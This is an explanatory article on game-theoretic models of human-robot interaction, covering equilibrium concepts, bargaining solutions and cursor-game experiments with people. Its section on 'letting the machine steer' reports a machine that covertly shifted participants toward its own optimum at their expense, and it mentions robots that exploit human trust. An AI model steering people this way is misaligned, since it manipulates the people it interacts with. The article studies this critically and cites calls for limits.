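# Game-theoretic models of human-robot interaction with non-zero-sum payoffs

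## People and robots as players with separate payoffs

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on the actions of more than one party. A person and a robot face such decisions whenever they act on the same thing at the same time, as when a driver and a steering assistant turn one wheel, or a pedestrian and a delivery robot want the same stretch of pavement. To model the encounter as a game, engineers write down what each side can do and how good each possible result is for each side. From this they work out how the robot should act, given what the person is likely to do.

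Many of these games are non-zero-sum, meaning that the players' gains and losses do not cancel out. The person and the robot can both do well or both do badly, and they may still prefer different good outcomes.

### The parts of a game

The participants in a game are its *players*. Wagner, in *Creating and Using Matrix Representations of Social Interaction*, takes over the usual formal definition from game theory for use on a robot. There is a finite set of players, here numbered 1 to $N$. Each player $i$ has a non-empty set $A^i$ of *actions*, and each has a utility function

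$$u^i : A^1 \times \cdots \times A^N \to \mathbb{R}$$

which assigns a number to every combination of actions the players might choose. That number is the player's *payoff*, or utility, and it measures how good the outcome is for that player. Wagner counts it as reward minus cost, so a payoff of zero leaves the player no better and no worse off than before. Control engineers usually work with a *cost* instead, which is a payoff with the sign reversed; their players minimise where an economist's players maximise.

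Suppose a person and a robot reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. Each can go or wait. Each pair of payoffs lists the person's first and the robot's second.

| | Robot goes | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| Person goes | (0, 0) | (5, 2) |
| Person waits | (2, 4) | (1, 1) |

If the person and the robot both go, they block each other and get nothing. If both wait, they lose time. If one goes and the other waits, the one who goes first does best, and the one who waits still gets through afterwards, for a payoff of 2.

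A *strategy* is a complete rule for choosing actions. When both players choose once and at the same time, a strategy is just a single action. If the person can watch the robot's first movement before choosing, their strategy can depend on that movement, as in "wait if the robot is already moving, otherwise go".

A player's *best response* is the action or strategy that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the other does. The person's best response is to go if the robot waits (a payoff of 5 rather than 1) and to wait if the robot goes (2 rather than 0). The robot's best response is likewise to go if the person waits (4 rather than 1) and to wait if the person goes (2 rather than 0). The outcomes (5, 2), where the person goes and the robot waits, and (2, 4), where the robot goes and the person waits, are both Nash equilibria because each player is giving a best response to the other.

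An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. The standoff at (1, 1) is not Pareto-optimal, since both players would gain if either one passed first. The two outcomes in which one player passes first are Pareto-optimal, because switching between them always hurts someone. Moving from (5, 2) to (2, 4), for example, raises the robot's payoff by 2 but lowers the person's by 3. Pareto optimality therefore rules out the standoff and the collision but does not determine who should go first.

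### Opposed, identical and mixed interests

In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Roboticists use this structure mainly for safety. In *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025), the robot chooses actions to minimise a cost while the modelled person chooses actions to maximise it, within bounds that a designer sets. If the person commits first, the robot can fit its reply to the person's plan, and the resulting cost is the game's lower value. If the robot commits first and the person replies with the worst available sequence, the resulting cost is the upper value. Designers can use this model to protect against the worst case without believing that people want to wreck the robot's task.

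In the doorway example, that protection can leave both players worse off. A robot that plans as though the person wanted only to lower its payoff will always wait, because going could bring it 0 and waiting brings at least 1. This works well enough when the person walks straight through, but if the person has stopped to let the robot pass, both wait and the payoffs are (1, 1), although both would have preferred (2, 4).

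In a *common-payoff game*, both players receive the same payoff from every outcome, so they have no conflict of interest, but they can still fail to coordinate. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes an "identical payoff game" that a person and a robot repeat for a fixed number of rounds, both trying to maximize the total reward. The game is difficult because the robot knows the true reward for every pair of actions from the start, while the person may begin with mistaken beliefs about the rewards and learns the correct values gradually. The robot's best action therefore depends on how much the person has learned so far.

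In a *general-sum game*, the players' payoffs have no fixed relation, so their interests may partly agree and partly conflict. "Non-zero-sum" is a looser term because it literally includes common-payoff games too. *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (Bansal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses general-sum games to model people and robots who share a workspace while pursuing separate goals. Neither player's payoff need depend on whether the other finishes its task, but their decisions still affect each other because both do worse when they get in each other's way.

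The doorway game is neither zero-sum nor common-payoff. Its four outcomes have payoff sums of 7, 6, 2 and 0, whereas a zero-sum game would have sums of zero throughout, and the two players receive different payoffs in (5, 2) and (2, 4), whereas a common-payoff game would give them equal ones. The zero and unit of a payoff scale are arbitrary, but shifting or stretching the robot's numbers would not change this classification, because the robot's preferences would stay the same. Both players prefer any orderly passage to a standoff, so their preferences are not opposed as a zero-sum game requires. Each player most prefers to go first, so they do not rank the outcomes alike as a common-payoff game requires.

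### Who writes the robot's payoff

The robot has no stake of its own in who goes through the doorway first, so the designer chose its payoff of 4 for going first by deciding how much prompt delivery was worth compared with the other outcomes. The person's payoff of 5 is the designer's estimate of what a real person cares about, and that estimate can be wrong.

A person and a robot have "independent utility functions" when the model gives each their own function and doesn't require the two to be equal or to be negatives of each other. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) models interaction in general as a dynamic game in which the robot and the person each have a reward function with its own parameters, and neither necessarily knows the other's parameters. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) also allows the parameters to differ, but in its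 model the robot knows both sets and the person knows only their own.

The phrase does not mean that each player's payoff is unaffected by what the other does. At the doorway the two functions are independent, and yet the person's payoff from going is 5 or 0 depending entirely on the robot. Nor does it mean that the robot must be selfish. A designer can write concern for the person straight into the robot's function, for instance by adding a fraction $w$ of the person's payoff to the robot's original one. The robot then gets $2 + 5w$ when the person goes first and $4 + 2w$ when it goes first itself. It prefers to let the person through whenever

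$$2 + 5w > 4 + 2w, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

At $w = 1$ the robot's payoffs for the two passages are 7 and 6, but its best responses stay the same. If the person waits, even this considerate robot does better by going, because neither gets through if both wait. Concern for the person changes which outcome the robot prefers, but the two still have to settle who moves.

### Two meanings of "cooperative"

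Game theory uses "cooperative" differently from ordinary speech, in which two parties cooperate when they help each other or work towards a shared goal. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) contrasts its theory, in which each participant acts independently, with the earlier cooperative theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which analyses the coalitions that players can form. Modern cooperative theory assumes that players can communicate, form coalitions and sign binding agreements, according to *Game Theory*, a teaching page for students of human-robot interaction.

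That assumption does not require identical goals. In the description of the textbook *A Course on Cooperative Game Theory*, the participants' objectives are partly in harmony and partly in conflict. They gain by making an agreement but disagree over how to divide the gains, which is the bargaining problem. Two people who dislike each other can therefore play a cooperative game in the technical sense, though not the everyday one, by signing an enforceable contract. Conversely, a devoted team that cannot make binding commitments is playing a non-cooperative game, even if its members' payoffs are identical.

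Robotics papers use "cooperative" both loosely and in the technical sense, which assumes that players can make binding agreements. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) models what it calls a human-robot cooperative system, in which the state changes through its own drift plus one input from the person and one from the robot. The label alone does not establish that the two can make binding agreements. *Modeling and analysis of pHRI with Differential Game Theory* (2023), on robots in physical contact with people, uses the technical sense. It argues that a person and a robot usually do better under a cooperative solution than when each acts independently, provided that both consent to it. In its setup, the robot's program follows the cooperative solution, and the person knows this. The program can bind the robot to that solution, but nothing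 comparable binds the person, who may push harder than the solution prescribes. The technical assumption therefore fits the robot more easily than the person.

### Outcome matrices for social robots

Two 2008 publications applied this way of thinking to human-robot interaction in different terms. *Human-robot interaction as a cooperative game* (Lee and Hwang, 2008) appeared in the collection *Trends in Intelligent Systems and Computer Engineering*. *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction* (Wagner and Arkin, 2008) drew on interdependence theory, which the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut had developed to explain how people adjust their behaviour to the pattern of rewards and costs in a situation. The theory represents a situation as an *outcome matrix*, which has the same form as the doorway table.

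Wagner and Arkin's running example is a toxic spill with injured victims. An autonomous robot and a second robot that a person controls remotely each choose between rescuing a victim and cleaning up a hazard. Wagner and Arkin chose the payoffs so that the autonomous robot preferred cleaning and the person's robot preferred rescue. The autonomous robot's payoff was the number of hazards if it chose cleaning and half the number of victims if it chose rescue. The payoff for the person's robot was the number of victims if it chose rescue and half the number of hazards if it chose cleaning. In the independent version, each robot received its payoff whatever the other did. In the dependent version, both received zero unless they chose the same task.

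What they proposed was a procedure for reading the character of a situation off its matrix. It splits the variation in each player's payoffs into a part that the player's own action controls ($BC$), a part that the partner's action controls ($PC$) and a part that depends on the combination ($JC$). With $R$ for the robot and $H$ for the person, the robot's *interdependence* is

$$\frac{PC_R^2 + JC_R^2}{BC_R^2 + PC_R^2 + JC_R^2},$$

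which runs from 0, where the partner makes no difference, to 1, where the robot's own choice makes none by itself. The *correspondence* of the two players' outcomes is

$$\frac{2\,(BC_R\,PC_H + BC_H\,PC_R + JC_R\,JC_H)}{BC_R^2 + PC_R^2 + JC_R^2 + BC_H^2 + PC_H^2 + JC_H^2}.$$

This second number is −1 in a zero-sum game, +1 in a common-payoff game, and somewhere between the two in a general-sum game.

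In the doorway example, the robot gains 0.5 by going rather than waiting, averaged over what the person does. It loses 1.5 if the person goes rather than waits, and it gains 2.5 if the two choose different actions rather than the same one. The corresponding figures for the person are 1, −2 and 3. The robot's interdependence is 8.5/8.75, or about 0.97, and the correspondence is 10/22.75, or about 0.44. The robot's payoff depends heavily on what the person does, and their interests agree more than they conflict.

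Wagner and Arkin then had the robot act on a transformed matrix. Under *max_own* the robot keeps its own payoffs, under *max_other* it uses the partner's, and under *max_joint* it uses the sum of the two. They describe *max_joint* as cooperation, a third sense of the word that involves no binding agreement. Under *min_risk* the robot looks for the best guaranteed result. To match rules to situations, they generated 1,000 random matrices of each of three types and had a simulated robot try every rule. *Max_own* did best where interdependence was low, *max_joint* where interdependence was high and interests agreed, and *min_risk* where interdependence was high and interests clashed. The margins were modest. Where interdependence was high and interests agreed, *max_joint* earned the robot 16.03 on average and *max_own* 15.01.

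Under these rules, the robot uses *max_joint* at the doorway and waits. A person who pursues their own largest payoff goes, and the result is (5, 2). If the robot had also followed *max_own*, both would have gone and collided. But *max_joint* adds the person's payoffs to the robot's as though both were measured on the same scale. Multiplying all the robot's payoffs by five changes none of its preferences, but it raises the sum from 7 to 15 when the person goes first and from 6 to 22 when the robot does. A robot using *max_joint* would then go first and collide with the person, who still goes.

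In the simulated spill, with 30 trials per condition, the procedure made no difference in the independent situation. In the dependent situation, the robot that used it took part in 18 rescues, compared with 8 for a robot that always followed *max_own*, and the total outcome rose from 173 to 282. In a second simulation, with 100 runs of 1,000 random matrices each, the procedure earned about 14,330 per run, about 3 per cent more than the best of four fixed rules. A robot that knew its partner's choices in advance would have earned about 15,460.

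These results compare algorithms and are not evidence about people. Wagner himself operated the "human" robot in the spill, always following *max_own*, and a program with the same rule replaced the person in the second simulation. The paper presents its procedure as better than game theory in one respect: it assumes nothing about the partner, whereas game theory assumes a rational one. But Wagner and Arkin chose the rule for each situation by testing against a partner who always followed *max_own*, so their tuning did rely on an assumption about the partner. Wagner later listed other assumptions of game theory, including that players know the whole game and that payoffs stay fixed. The first applies only to the textbook case, as he partly concedes by mentioning Bayesian games, which allow for uncertainty.

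The assumption about the partner matters more, because not everyone follows *max_own*. If a courteous person stops at the doorway, the robot that has learned to wait also stops, and each receives a payoff of 1.

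## Nash, Stackelberg and other equilibria of independent players

When a courteous person and a waiting robot stall at the doorway, each has misjudged what the other will do. In an *equilibrium*, each player's assumption about the other is correct, and each does as well as they can given that assumption. Game theorists have several equilibrium concepts because players can assume different things. A player might take the other's action as fixed, expect the other to react, or commit to an action first to shape that reaction.

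### Nash equilibrium

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player moves first, and each treats the other's strategy as fixed. The two equilibria at the doorway, (5, 2) and (2, 4), are *pure* because each player picks a single action. A player can also choose randomly among actions, so *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions* defines a strategy as a probability distribution over actions. Two distributions that are best responses to each other form a *mixed* equilibrium, unless each assigns probability 1 to a single action.

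To find the mixed equilibrium at the doorway, let the person go with probability $p$ and the robot with probability $q$. A player has reason to randomise only if both actions bring the same expected payoff; otherwise the player would take the better action every time. The robot expects $4(1-p)$ from going and $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$ from waiting. The person expects $5(1-q)$ from going and $2q + (1-q) = 1+q$ from waiting. Setting each pair equal gives

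$$4(1-p) = 1+p \;\Rightarrow\; p = \tfrac{3}{5}, \qquad 5(1-q) = 1+q \;\Rightarrow\; q = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The person then receives about 1.67 on average and the robot 1.6. Both do worse than in either pure equilibrium, where even the one who yields receives 2. They both go and block each other 40 per cent of the time, and both wait another 13 per cent of the time, so one goes while the other waits in fewer than half of the encounters.

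The mixed equilibrium is also hard to believe as a description of people, because each player's probability depends on the other player's payoffs. Suppose the person is in a hurry and values going first at 8 instead of 5. The person's probability of going stays at 3/5, since it is set only by what keeps the robot indifferent, while the robot's probability of going rises from 2/3 to 7/9. The model therefore predicts that a hurried person is no more likely to go than a relaxed one, but faces a robot that is more likely to go.

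### Commitment and Stackelberg equilibrium

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to an action first. The follower sees this action and plays a best response to it. The leader anticipates this response when choosing its action.

If the person leads at the doorway, stepping forward makes the robot wait, and the person gets 5. Hanging back makes the robot go, and the person gets 2. The person therefore steps forward, and the outcome is (5, 2). If the robot leads, it goes first for the same reason, and the outcome is (2, 4). Whichever side commits first, the outcome is the pure Nash equilibrium that the leader prefers. The follower gets 2, which is still more than the average from the mixed equilibrium.

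For a commitment to work, the follower has to see it and believe it. A robot that rolls forward but brakes whenever someone steps in front of it has not committed to going. Its rule is "go if the person waits, wait if the person goes", which is just its best response. This makes the robot the follower even if it moved first, and anyone who notices can walk through every time.

### Committing to a rule, and anticipating each other's reactions

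The robot's braking rule is what game theorists call a *policy*, a function from the other player's action to one's own. In a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader commits to a policy instead of an action. The follower knows or discovers the policy and chooses its best action given how the leader will respond. The leader picks the policy so that the follower's self-interested choice produces the outcome the leader wants. Yu-Chi Ho and other control theorists developed the idea in the early 1980s as a theory of incentives. At the doorway, a policy gains the robot nothing extra, because committing to go already secures its highest payoff. A policy becomes useful when the leader's favourite outcome requires an action that the follower would not choose if the leader just committed to its own action in that outcome.

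In a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*, each player holds a *conjecture*, a belief about how the other's action will change if their own does, and chooses the best action given that belief. The equilibrium is consistent if each player's conjecture matches the policy the other actually follows. Neither player leads, but both anticipate a reaction as a leader would, so Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium*, suggest thinking of a conjectural equilibrium as a "double sided Stackelberg equilibrium".

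Consistent conjectures do not always have a convenient form. In an example from *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025), two competing firms have quadratic marginal costs, and their consistent conjectures may not be polynomials. For players with quadratic costs and straight-line conjectures, Calderone and colleagues reduced the question of whether consistent conjectures exist to whether a pair of coupled matrix equations has a solution.

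### A game that separates the four concepts

At the doorway both Stackelberg outcomes are also Nash equilibria, so watching someone walk through would not reveal which concept describes their behaviour. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, built a game in which the four equilibria fall at four different points. The person chooses a number $h$ and the machine a number $m$. Each wants to minimise a cost:

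$$c_H(h,m) = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125},$$

$$c_M(h,m) = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + h^2 - hm.$$

The person's cost falls to zero at $h = 0.1$, $m = 0.7$, and the machine's falls to zero at $h = m = 0$. Their interests are neither identical nor opposed, so this is a general-sum game.

For the Nash equilibrium, differentiate each player's cost with respect to that player's own action while holding the other's fixed, and set the result to zero. This gives two best-response lines:

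$$h = \tfrac{1}{3}m - \tfrac{2}{15}, \qquad m = h.$$

They cross at $h = m = -0.2$.

If the person leads, the machine will end up on its own line, $m = h$. The person can put that into their cost before minimising:

$$c_H(h,h) = \tfrac{2}{5}h^2 - \tfrac{4}{25}h + \tfrac{12}{125}.$$

The lowest point is at $h = 0.2$, so the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium is $h = m = 0.2$. At the Nash point, the person would have no reason to change $h$ if $m$ stayed fixed, but $m$ changes in response, and a higher $m$ makes the person better off.

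When the machine leads with a policy $m = Lh$, a small increase in $h$ from $h = m = 0$ affects the person's cost in two ways. It raises the cost directly at a rate of $2/15$, and it raises $m$ at a rate of $L$, which lowers the cost at a rate of $22L/75$. These effects cancel when $L = 5/11$. The person's cost along the line $m = \tfrac{5}{11}h$ is U-shaped, so its minimum is at $h = 0$. A person who minimises their own cost therefore chooses $h = 0$, and the policy sets $m = 0$, which is the machine's optimum. This is the machine-led reverse Stackelberg equilibrium.

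In the conjectural equilibrium both players have policies with slopes, $L_H$ for the person and $L_M$ for the machine. A person who expects $m$ to change by $L_M$ for each unit of $h$ minimises their cost where

$$\left(h - \tfrac{1}{3}m + \tfrac{2}{15}\right) + L_M\left(\tfrac{7}{15}m - \tfrac{1}{3}h - \tfrac{22}{75}\right) = 0.$$

Solving for $h$ gives the slope of the person's policy. The same step for the machine, whose condition is $(m-h) + L_H(2h-m) = 0$, gives the slope of the machine's:

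$$L_H = \frac{7L_M - 5}{5L_M - 15}, \qquad L_M = \frac{1 - 2L_H}{1 - L_H}.$$

Both equations hold when $2L_M^2 + L_M - 5 = 0$. One solution is $L_M \approx 1.35$ with $L_H \approx -0.54$, which gives actions of about $h = 0.276$ and $m = 0.373$. The other solution, $L_M \approx -1.85$, is unstable, so players who start near it and keep adjusting to each other move away from it.

Putting each pair of actions into the two cost functions gives the stakes.

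| Equilibrium | Who commits first | $h$ | $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nobody; each takes the other's action as fixed | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | The person, to an action | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations | Nobody; each correctly expects a reaction | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine-led reverse Stackelberg | The machine, to a policy | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

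### Three experiments with people

Chasnov and colleagues recruited 60 people on Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, to play this game in a web browser, 20 for each of three experiments. Participants set $h$ by moving a mouse or finger horizontally, from −1 at the left edge of the window to 1 at the right. A bar on the screen showed their current cost, and they were told to keep the bar as small as possible. Its height was the square root of the cost, which makes small differences near the bottom easier to see. Participants never saw $m$. They received a flat 2 dollars for 10 to 14 minutes, whatever cost they reached. The figures below come from the 2023 preprint; a journal version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

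#### Changing how fast the machine adapts

In the first experiment the machine moved $m$ a step at a time in the direction that lowered its own cost, 60 times a second:

$$m^{+} = m - \alpha(m - h) = (1-\alpha)m + \alpha h.$$

The adaptation rate $\alpha$ sets how quickly $m$ catches up with $h$. The machine takes about six seconds to close two thirds of the gap between them at $\alpha = 0.003$, and about 0.05 seconds at $\alpha = 0.3$. It copies the person immediately at $\alpha = 1$ and does not adapt at $\alpha = 0$, where the researchers fixed it at its Nash action, −0.2. Each person played two 40-second trials at each of seven rates, in random order. Randomly flipping the controls left to right made it harder to memorise where the good spot was.

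People's actions moved from the Nash equilibrium (−0.2) to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium (0.2) as the machine responded faster. Against the fixed machine, their average action did not differ significantly from −0.2 ($P = 0.20$) and was far from 0.2. Against the machine that copied them immediately, it did not differ significantly from 0.2 ($P = 0.49$) and was far from −0.2. The person's cost fell, as the theory predicts for a leader.

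This result depends on how people searched. The bar showed their cost after the machine had reacted, so with a fast machine, someone who nudged the cursor and watched the bar was sampling $c_H(h,h)$, whose minimum is the Stackelberg action. If people had instead adjusted $h$ by following the slope of their cost with $m$ held fixed, the machine's speed would not have changed where play settled, because both players' slopes are zero only at the Nash point. Chasnov and colleagues reproduced the shift by simulating a player who tries a small change, lets the machine take several steps and then compares costs. Participants could therefore have become Stackelberg leaders by trial and error, without thinking about how the machine would respond.

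At the two extreme rates, the machine either stands still or copies the person, so the person only has to find the minimum of a curve. The agreement with theory at these rates is good evidence that people can do this, but weaker evidence that two players who can both change their strategies reach an equilibrium.

#### Letting the machine learn how the person reacts

In the second experiment the machine followed a policy, $m = L_M h$, and estimated the slope of the person's policy, $L_H$. Trials lasted 20 seconds and came in pairs. In one trial of each pair, the machine added a small constant to its policy. The change in the person's median action, divided by the change in the machine's, gave the estimate of $L_H$. The machine then adopted the slope that was best against that estimate, using the formula for $L_M$ above, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

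The slope $L_M$ started at 1, which puts the person at the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. If people respond optimally, it should rise to 1.17 and then to 1.26, with each round roughly halving the distance to 1.35. By the last round, both players' slopes had moved significantly from their starting values and did not differ significantly from their values at the conjectural equilibrium.

The actions fit the predictions less well. By the end, they had moved significantly away from 0.2 but still fell significantly short of the predicted 0.276 ($P = 0.02$). The main text therefore describes the shift as significant in policies but not in actions.

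This left the machine worse off, even though it chose the best reply to its current estimate in every round. Its predicted cost more than doubles between the two equilibria, from 0.020 to 0.043, while the person's falls from 0.080 to 0.060. The person adjusted each time the machine changed its policy, and the machine's calculation did not account for that.

#### Letting the machine steer

In the third experiment, the machine did allow for the person's adjustment to its policy. Trials again came in pairs, but now the machine varied the slope of its policy between the two trials, compared its own median cost in each, and then moved the slope in the direction that lowered that cost. These costs already reflected any adjustment by the person. The machine never estimated the person's cost function.

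The machine's slope again started at $L_M = 1$. Over ten rounds, people's actions moved from the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium towards the machine's optimum at zero. Their final actions did not differ significantly from zero ($P = 0.07$), nor did the machine's cost differ significantly from its minimum. The slope fell but remained significantly above 5/11.

The paper reports 20 people, but its $t$ values and effect sizes for this experiment fit about ten observations. With 20, the $t$ value of 2.1 reported for the final actions would be right at the threshold for a significant difference from zero. The final actions were far from 0.2, so the direction of the shift is not in doubt, but it is less certain whether people fully reached the machine's optimum.

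The team repeated this experiment with a different starting slope and with nine locations for the machine's optimum. They also repeated all three experiments with non-quadratic costs, with 20 new people in each. In every case the distribution of actions shifted towards the predicted equilibrium, so the pattern doesn't depend on one pair of cost functions.

Chasnov and colleagues describe the steering as optimising the machine's cost "at the human's expense", and it did raise the person's cost from 0.080 at the starting point to 0.096 at the machine's optimum. But the person's cost would have been 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium, where each side takes the other's action as given, so steering left them better off than that outcome would have. How much steering hurts or helps the person depends on the two cost functions, both of which the researchers chose for this game.

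Even with that qualification, the more general worry remains that a machine can steer people. It could do so here because people responded optimally to what they saw in every round. A person who worked out what the machine was doing could resist, for example by accepting a larger bar for a while so that the policy no longer benefited the machine. Participants had little chance of working this out, because the machine's action was hidden and they played for only ten to fourteen minutes. The paper concludes that algorithms may need limits where a machine's goals conflict with people's.

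*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) also studies steering, but in theory, without human participants. It examines when a player can learn, through repeated play, to lead a *no-regret* learner to a Stackelberg equilibrium. A no-regret learner is an algorithm that, over a long run, earns an average payoff almost as high as the best single action in hindsight. The paper leaves open the case in which neither player's payoffs are known, which is closer to a robot's situation when it interacts with a stranger.

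### More dimensions, and a display that made people worse off

The same University of Washington group then tested whether adaptation speed has the same effect in a larger game. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the person, the machine or both had a two-dimensional action, with 30 people in each version. Participants tried to keep a circle small instead of a bar. When both actions were two-dimensional, the Nash equilibrium put the person's cursor at (−0.25, −0.25) and the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium put it at (0.25, 0.25). Median actions were near the Nash point at an adaptation rate of 0.001, near the middle at 0.01 and near the Stackelberg point at 0.1. The person's cost fell as the rate rose.

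Another 30 people played with a seven-by-seven grid of dots around the cursor, each shaded to show what the cost would be at that spot, with lighter dots for lower costs. Outcomes still moved from Nash towards Stackelberg as the machine's rate increased, but at a given rate people tended to end up closer to Nash than with the plain circle. At the middle rate this raised their cost.

The extra information in the grid hurt because it showed the cost of nearby positions with the machine's current action held fixed, which is the assumption behind a Nash best response. Someone who follows the light dots therefore ignores how the machine will react. With only the circle, people had to move and see what happened, including the machine's reaction. The researchers suggest that people relied on the grid when the machine was slow and harder to anticipate, and on the colour under the cursor when it was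 fast. They did not measure where participants looked, so this remains a guess. The result is still useful to anyone designing a robot's display, because it shows that an accurate picture of the present can lead people away from the better outcome they would have found by experiment.

A machine can use people's reactions for their benefit as well. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) studied a game in which the person chose $h$, the machine chose $m$, and both had the cost $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2$. Only the person could see this cost, so the machine had to find the minimum from the person's actions. It first held $m$ at its current guess $\hat m$ and learned the best $h$ by observing where the person settled. It then tied its action to the person's, so that $m$ rose whenever $h$ did. This gave the person a reason to shift $h$ away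 from its best value to move $m$ towards a better one, and the machine took the resulting $m$ as its new guess. If people respond optimally, this halves the error in $\hat m$ each round once the machine has the right $h$.

Eighty people played the one-dimensional version, ten for each of the machine's eight starting guesses, which were spaced around the minimum. Another 20 played each of three versions with more dimensions. The machine's guesses converged on the minimum in all four versions. The evidence so far comes from people moving a cursor, but the method could suit an exoskeleton, which is meant to reduce the energy its wearer spends walking but usually cannot measure it.

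### What the experiments leave open

In all of these studies, the researchers wrote the person's cost function, displayed its value and asked participants to make it small. They did this deliberately, because when the cost is known, any gap between theory and behaviour has to come from how people play and not from a wrong guess about their preferences. Isa, Ratliff and Burden call the use of prescribed costs a key limitation. Outside the laboratory, a robot is not given a person's cost function. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes an experiment that estimated people's costs while a robot assisted their wrist movements. It found what the paper calls "apparent Nash equilibria", but the estimate itself assumes part of the theory under test.

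The task removed most of what makes an encounter with a robot strategic. In the original game, each participant controlled one number and saw one bar. They could not see the machine act, threaten it, signal to it or resent it. Participants who thought the bar was a slightly unpredictable slider would have behaved the same way as those who knew they had an opponent. One participant wrote afterwards that they "didn't understand the aim of the study". At a doorway, people can see the robot coming, and they may hold back out of politeness or push through because they dislike giving way to a machine.

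The point where play settles also does not reveal how people reached it. Waggoner (2026) raises this objection in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, responding to a related study by Madduri and colleagues, who used game theory to analyse people controlling a device with electrical signals from their muscles. Waggoner argues that their procedure recovers the joint behaviour of person and machine but does not in general identify how the person adapts. The cursor experiments face a similar difficulty, because trial and error in the simulations led to the same points as a deliberate calculation of the machine's policy would have. The two methods could lead to different outcomes in a game where experimenting is dangerous, as it would be for a pedestrian who repeatedly stepped in front of a delivery robot to learn about its cost function.

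### Outcomes that independent players cannot hold

In this game, the Nash, human-led Stackelberg and conjectural equilibria are not Pareto-optimal. If the person chose $h = 0.1$ and the machine $m = 0.2$, their costs would be 0.058 and 0.010, respectively, which is lower for both than at any of those three equilibria. The fourth equilibrium, the machine's own optimum, is Pareto-optimal because any move away from it raises the machine's cost.

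Players who choose independently will not stay at (0.1, 0.2), however. If the person stays at 0.1, the machine can halve its cost by moving to 0.1 as well. If the machine stays at 0.2, the person does better by moving to about −0.07. Each has a reason to leave (0.1, 0.2), even though it is better for both than where they will end up, so they can stay there only if something binds them to it.

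## Cooperative solution concepts for dividing the gains

Even when both players are bound to a joint plan, they still have to choose one, and the best plan for the person may be the worst for the robot. *The Two Person Bargaining Problem* (Narahari, 2012) models this choice using a feasible set and a disagreement point. The *feasible set* contains every pair of payoffs the players could reach together, including average payoffs from choosing among plans by lot. The *disagreement point* is the pair of payoffs they receive if they don't agree.

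Let the person and the robot at the doorway meet every day, and let them agree that the person goes first in a share $p$ of their encounters. Their average payoffs are

$$u_H = 5p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 3p, \qquad u_R = 2p + 4(1-p) = 4 - 2p.$$

If they fail to agree, both stop and wait, so the disagreement point is (1, 1). The person's gain from an agreement is $1+3p$ and the robot's is $3-2p$. Both gains are positive for every $p$ from 0 to 1, so each player prefers any of these agreements to none. But raising $p$ helps the person and hurts the robot.

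### Nash's axioms and the product of gains

In 1950 John Nash wrote down conditions that a reasonable rule for choosing the agreement should meet, and proved that only one rule meets them all. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists four:

1. Pareto optimality: the rule always picks a Pareto-optimal agreement.
2. Symmetry: players in identical positions receive the same.
3. Invariance to affine transformations: shifting or stretching one player's payoff scale does not change the agreement.
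4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the rule would not have picked does not change its choice.

Narahari adds a fifth condition, that neither player receives less than at the disagreement point, but notes that it is unnecessary whenever some agreement would help both players.

The rule that satisfies these axioms picks the agreement with the largest product of gains. At the doorway the product is

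$$(1+3p)(3-2p) = 3 + 7p - 6p^2,$$

which peaks at $p = 7/12$. The person goes first in slightly more than half of the encounters, and the average payoffs are (3.75, 2.83).

It is not obvious why fairness should involve multiplying anything, but the doorway numbers show where the product comes from. At $p = 7/12$ the person gains 11/4 and the robot 11/6. Use these two amounts as the units for measuring each player's gain. Then for every $p$,

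$$\tfrac{4}{11}(1+3p) + \tfrac{6}{11}(3-2p) = 2.$$

The possible agreements now lie on a straight line along which the two gains add up to 2. If the whole line from (2, 0) to (0, 2) were available, the players would be in identical positions, so symmetry and Pareto optimality would require (1, 1). In the doorway problem, only the part between (0.36, 1.64) and (1.45, 0.55) is available. That part contains (1, 1), so by the fourth axiom (1, 1) is still the solution. Converting back to the original units, which the third axiom allows, gives $p = 7/12$.

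*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* notes that when two players bargain by taking turns making offers, the equilibrium also approaches Nash's solution as both become very patient. In such models, a player who minds delay less gets more. A robot would therefore have a bargaining advantage if its designer left a penalty for waiting out of its payoff function.

### Three rivals to the product

The *Kalai-Smorodinsky* rule looks at the most each player could hope to gain. At the doorway that is 4 for the person, who could go from 1 to 5, and 3 for the robot, which could go from 1 to 4. The rule gives both players the same fraction of their maximum:

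$$\frac{1+3p}{4} = \frac{3-2p}{3} \;\Rightarrow\; p = \tfrac{9}{17}.$$

Each gets about 65 per cent of its largest possible gain.

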